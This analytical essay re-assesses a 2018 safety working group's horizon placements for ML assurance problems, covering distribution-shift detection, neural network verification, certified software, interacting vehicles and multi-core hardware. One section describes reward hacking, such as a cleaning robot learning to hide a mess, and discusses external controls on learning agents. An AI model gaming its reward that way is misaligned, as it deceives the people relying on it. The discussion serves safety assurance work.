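| Detecting distribution shift | First | Confined | First with controlled inputs, second in the open |
| Verifying neural networks mathematically | Second | Solved, for small networks | First for small networks, second for large ones |
| Certified machine-learning software | Second | Avoided by redesign | First for small networks, second for large ones |
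| Reward hacking in systems that learn in use | Third | Avoided by redesign | Third |
| Independently designed systems | Third | New standard of evidence | Second for pairs of vehicles, third for whole fleets |
| New hardware | Third | New standard of evidence | First for multi-core processors, second for stranger chips |

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The SASWG thought that a hospital could soon detect when its scans no longer resembled those its neural network was trained on. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, reviewed detection methods for a much wider range of machines, including cars, drones and ships. They found significant recent progress in putting detectors into practice, but also many unsolved problems. Detectors outside image analysis have no standard baselines for comparison, and neural networks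 lack the theoretical guarantees that certification requires.

Their example of a traffic sign reader shows why the general problem is hard. A car built for Europe might meet a Chinese sign, which lies outside its operational design domain. It might also meet a European sign so rare that the training images include only a few examples, or a sign that the network failed to learn because of how its developers trained it. A detector that compares new images with the training images has a good chance of noticing the Chinese sign but little chance of noticing the sign the network failed to learn, which looks just like the training images.

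Detectors also raise alarms about changes that don't affect the task. A robot that learned to avoid collisions under white ceilings should work equally well under black ones, but a typical network becomes very uncertain there. Hodge and colleagues want detectors that consider only features relevant to the task. They also complain that some researchers treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety, although a system that works 99 per cent of the time can still cause serious accidents.

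How much errors matter depends heavily on the setting. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary images. A hospital that takes 100 scans a day gets about one false alarm daily, which a radiologist can easily check. A car whose camera takes ten pictures a second gets a false alarm every ten seconds and can't stop for each one. The car also needs results immediately, but Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report how long a detector takes to run, and fewer still consider the worst case.

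Large models trained on huge, varied collections of images have helped with detecting unfamiliar images. One of them, CLIP, picked out unfamiliar images that closely resembled familiar ones with over 90 per cent accuracy, given only the names of the unfamiliar categories. But someone has to supply those names, which is impossible for objects no one has anticipated. CLIP's training data may also have included similar images, which would make the test too easy.

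When safety engineers find that the training data cover part of the domain poorly, they currently tighten the requirements or shrink the domain. The SASWG's hospital relied on this kind of confinement from the start by accepting images only from approved scanners, so the 2018 placement was right for the hospital and should stay. For machines in open surroundings, the same task belongs in the second horizon, because engineers have many competing methods and no agreed way to choose among them.

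### Proving what a neural network will do

In 2018 the SASWG hoped that mathematical analysis could eventually provide the confidence in vehicles that statistics could not. One method it cited was Reluplex, a program that Guy Katz and colleagues had published the year before. They tested it on 45 small neural networks developed for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. A typical property they checked was that a network would never report the all-clear while another aircraft was directly ahead and approaching.

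Each of these networks had 300 neurons that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Each neuron is therefore either on or off, which gives 2^300 combinations, too many to check one by one. Reluplex first looked for a solution without deciding which neurons were on, and split the problem into cases only when it had to.

Most of the best recent programs use bounds: they take the range of possible inputs and calculate what range of outputs can follow. If the whole output range is acceptable, the property holds. But simple bounds are often too loose. Suppose two neurons both output x, which lies between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a program that tracks only the range of each neuron calculates that it lies between −1 and 1. Repeatedly halving the range of x and checking each piece reduces the error. Ten halvings bring it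 down to about 0.001, but this requires 1,024 separate checks. With five inputs, halving each range ten times would require 2^50 checks, or about a quadrillion.

The leading programs reduce this cost by recording how each neuron depends on the inputs, which removes the error in this example. They split the problem only where the bounds are still too loose, and they run the calculations on graphics processors. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the best tools have converged on this approach. The competition set problems on networks of very different sizes:

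| Network | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGGNet16, image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 |

The largest network has about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, but this exaggerates the progress since 2017 because the table lists everything the organisers set, whether or not the tools solved it. Some of the VGGNet16 problems also allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves the tool very few possibilities to consider.

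The properties are often very narrow. In one set of problems, a robot's camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre, and the tool has to show that the network still recognises the object in view. Such a proof does not cover what happens when the robot turns its head. The problems that cover every state a machine can be in, rather than small changes around one example, use networks with only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs.

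Transformers, the type of network behind most recent advances in AI, remain difficult to verify. The team that set the transformer problems used two networks that were much shallower and narrower than usual, and replaced one of their standard components. These networks classified only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. A year later, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still listed many transformer problems for which most tools returned no result.

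Kaulen and colleagues call neural network verification an open problem, which is true for networks that interpret pictures. For small networks with a few inputs and a written requirement, the problem is close enough to solved that commercial engineering software now covers it. MathWorks has included a worked example since its first release of 2026, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, which takes engineers through the proofs with the program that won the 2025 competition.

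Some projects combine proof with other evidence. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that follows pipes by sonar. Its developers verified the networks that interpret the sonar images and some aspects of the complete control system, and used simulation to check their models. Farrell and colleagues also note that some techniques well known to academics have never become regular practice. Engineers may therefore still face a problem years after researchers have solved it.

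### Software that engineers can certify

The SASWG hoped that certified machine-learning libraries would one day replace the free ones it distrusted, just as certified operating systems had appeared.

For small networks, developers can largely avoid the problem because the training library doesn't have to run on the aircraft. The 2019 guidance treats training software separately from operational software, since a developer may choose different languages and tools for each. An engineer can train a network with an ordinary library, freeze it, and copy its parameters into a short conventional program. The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters each, so such a program needs only about 13,000 multiplications per answer, and an engineer can check it under the existing aircraft software standard.

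A fault in the training library could still give the network bad weights. Aircraft engineers distinguish tools that can introduce an error into the finished product from tools that can only fail to detect one, and they demand more evidence for the first kind. A training library is the first kind, but developers can test or verify the frozen network independently of the library.

The verification program then has to be trustworthy. The 2025 competition includes a set of problems whose answers the organisers know in advance, to catch mistakes in the tools. Under the strictest rules, three of the seven tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Most of these answers came from a tool that searches by sampling and is not claimed to prove anything. The organisers would like each tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check.

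Redesign is much less practical for large networks. A vision system with a hundred million parameters usually needs a graphics processor and the manufacturer's software to produce results in time, and a short handwritten program would be far too slow. Certified software for these systems therefore still depends on someone paying for it. Small networks should move to the first horizon, and the rest should stay in the second until a supplier can show a regulator a complete case.

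### Learners that game their rewards

Reward hacking was one of five failures that led the SASWG to put online learning in its third horizon. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) survey newer systems, language models that plan, use software tools and remember earlier work. They find that standard reinforcement learning methods are still prone to exploiting badly specified goals in unsafe ways. They advise designing rewards rigorously and constraining what the system may do, much as researchers recommended in 2016.

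A developer can instead train the system entirely on recorded experience. This removes the physical danger of letting a machine experiment, which makes it attractive for hospitals and factories. Qi and colleagues warn that such a system may behave unpredictably if its surroundings differ even slightly from the recordings. Unsafe exploration, a problem from the third horizon, has been replaced by distribution shift, which is in the first or second depending on the setting. This is often an improvement, but it does not correct a bad reward. A cleaning robot trained on recordings could still learn that hiding a mess is rewarded as much as removing it, although its engineers would have time to notice before the robot reached a customer.

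The redesign has also become harder to rely on, because the distinction between frozen and learning systems has become less clear. An agent built on a language model may keep the same network for a year while its memory grows with every task, so its answer to the same request can change from one month to the next without retraining. A safety case based on the fact that the network is frozen would not account for these changes. Qi and colleagues list agents that change themselves among the field's open challenges.

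They recommend controls outside the learner, such as permission checks, restricted environments and programs that block dangerous actions. Like the conventional monitor that the SASWG considered in 2018, these controls may make the system less useful. Reward hacking should therefore stay in the third horizon for systems that keep learning in surroundings their designers don't control. Products have avoided this problem by not learning while in use.

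### Cars from different makers

In 2018 the SASWG could discuss the dangers of mixing driverless cars from competing manufacturers only as a hypothetical, but Waymo and Tesla now both run driverless cars in Austin.

Two cars that are safe separately could still collide. For example, two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour). The rear car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs 90 metres to stop. Its maker assumes that the front car brakes no harder than this and so needs 75 metres, which makes a gap of 15 metres enough. But the front car, made by another company, brakes at 9 metres per second squared and stops in 50 metres, so the gap should have been 40 metres. Neither company has made an error in its software, and each could present a sound safety case based on its own assumptions.

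The SASWG considered a central authority that would simulate every model of car. Engineers have since tried the less ambitious approach of standardising the assumptions. IEEE 2846, a standard from 2022, deals with what an automated car's safety models should assume about other road users. The IEEE (2026) lists a step-by-step guide to applying the standard, from April 2025, and an amendment from May 2026 that covers more scenarios and more kinds of road user. Each manufacturer has to show that its car behaves safely if other road users behave in reasonably foreseeable ways, but manufacturers don't have to exchange software or agree on a simulator.

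This is a new standard of evidence, and it covers only part of the problem. Two companies could use the same list of assumptions and still disagree about how hard a car can reasonably brake. The approach also suits encounters between a few vehicles better than effects that appear only when there are many. When trading programs set off a sudden market crash, each may be reacting reasonably to the current price. Similarly, a thousand cars taking the same detour could block an ambulance even if each made reasonable assumptions about its neighbours. Encounters between pairs of cars now have a plausible approach with disputed details, which puts them roughly in the second horizon, but the behaviour of mixed fleets should remain in the third.

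### Multi-core processors

The SASWG put new hardware in its hardest horizon partly because new kinds of chip can fail in new ways. Its example was multi-core processors, which already gave engineers trouble although they are simpler than the chips to come. The later history of multi-core processors is therefore a fair test of whether new hardware belonged in that horizon.

A multi-core processor runs several programs at once on separate cores, which usually share memory. Suppose a flight control program takes 6 milliseconds when it runs alone and has to finish within 10. If a program on another core keeps the shared memory busy, the first program may have to wait for its data and take 12. Its answer is still correct but arrives too late. Engineers call this interference, and it undermines their usual practice of testing each program separately.

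Aviation authorities had addressed this in a 2016 position paper, CAST-32A, which the SASWG cited. EASA turned the approach into formal guidance, AMC 20-193, in January 2022, and the FAA followed with AC 20-193 in January 2024. Applicants have to identify how programs on different cores can interfere with each other, limit the effects, and show that each program still finishes in time when all run together. They also have to plan for faults in the processor itself. The guidance is aimed at processors with more than one active core, so a cautious manufacturer can still avoid the problem by switching off all but one.

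Nobody found a general method for predicting interference in multi-core processors. The authorities instead decided what evidence would be enough for a particular processor, given its configuration and the programs it runs. Certifying multi-core processors has thus become a demanding but ordinary task.

At the 2025 verification competition, the organisers found a different hardware problem. Because of rounding, the same network could produce slightly different outputs from the same input on different machines. An input that made the network break a rule on one machine might not do so on another. When the organisers allowed for a discrepancy of one part in a million, they accepted more counterexamples, and the number of tools with wrong or unsupported answers rose from three to five. A proof about the mathematical network may therefore not hold for the network running on the chip in the aircraft,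 unless the proof allows for how that chip rounds.

Chips modelled on the brain are more complex and may fail in new ways, but these are weak reasons to think nobody can ever certify them. Certifying them fits better in the second horizon, among the problems that have no settled approach yet.

### Wrong placements and changed problems

Two of the six placements look wrong even for the time. The group's members knew that trustworthy software was mainly a matter of money, and that regulators had already begun to set out what they wanted from multi-core processors. The group soon took a milder view, writing in its 2019 guidance that existing standards adequately covered many of the considerations for software and hardware. In its defence, "new types of hardware" covers much more than multi-core processors, and designers may choose a chip that no existing guidance fits.

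Neural network verification was correctly placed in 2018, and research has since made part of the problem easier. Reward hacking was also well placed. The systems that do it have changed from imaginary cleaning robots to agents that handle email and write software, but no general remedy has appeared.

The other two problems are harder to judge because the questions changed. In 2018 the shift problem concerned one hospital and its approved scanners, but most later research addresses the broader problem of machines in open environments. The group never said that cars would soon be able to recognise everything unfamiliar, though someone who read only the recent literature might think it had been far too optimistic. The standards writers instead narrowed the problem of independently designed systems. The group had asked about every possible interaction, but they addressed only foreseeable behaviour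 on the road.

If these two also count as sound, four of the six placements do. Six cases are too few to say much about the method. If they were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of sound placements would run from about 22 to 96 per cent.

The six cases here are not a random sample of the problems in the 2018 paper. The paper lists 11 main problems, three in the first horizon and four in each of the others. Only one of the six cases comes from the first horizon, and two are parts of larger entries. Problems that make progress also leave more evidence, such as competitions, standards and products. There is no annual contest for keeping advisory systems advisory, so a lack of progress on that problem would be easy to miss.

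The result also depends on how finely one divides the problems. Verification counts as partly solved only if small networks are separated from large ones. Someone who treated all neural networks as one problem would say verification had not moved since 2018, while someone who looked only at collision avoidance for drones would say it had moved a long way. Both could claim to be applying the group's scheme correctly, because the group did not write down in advance what evidence would justify moving a problem.
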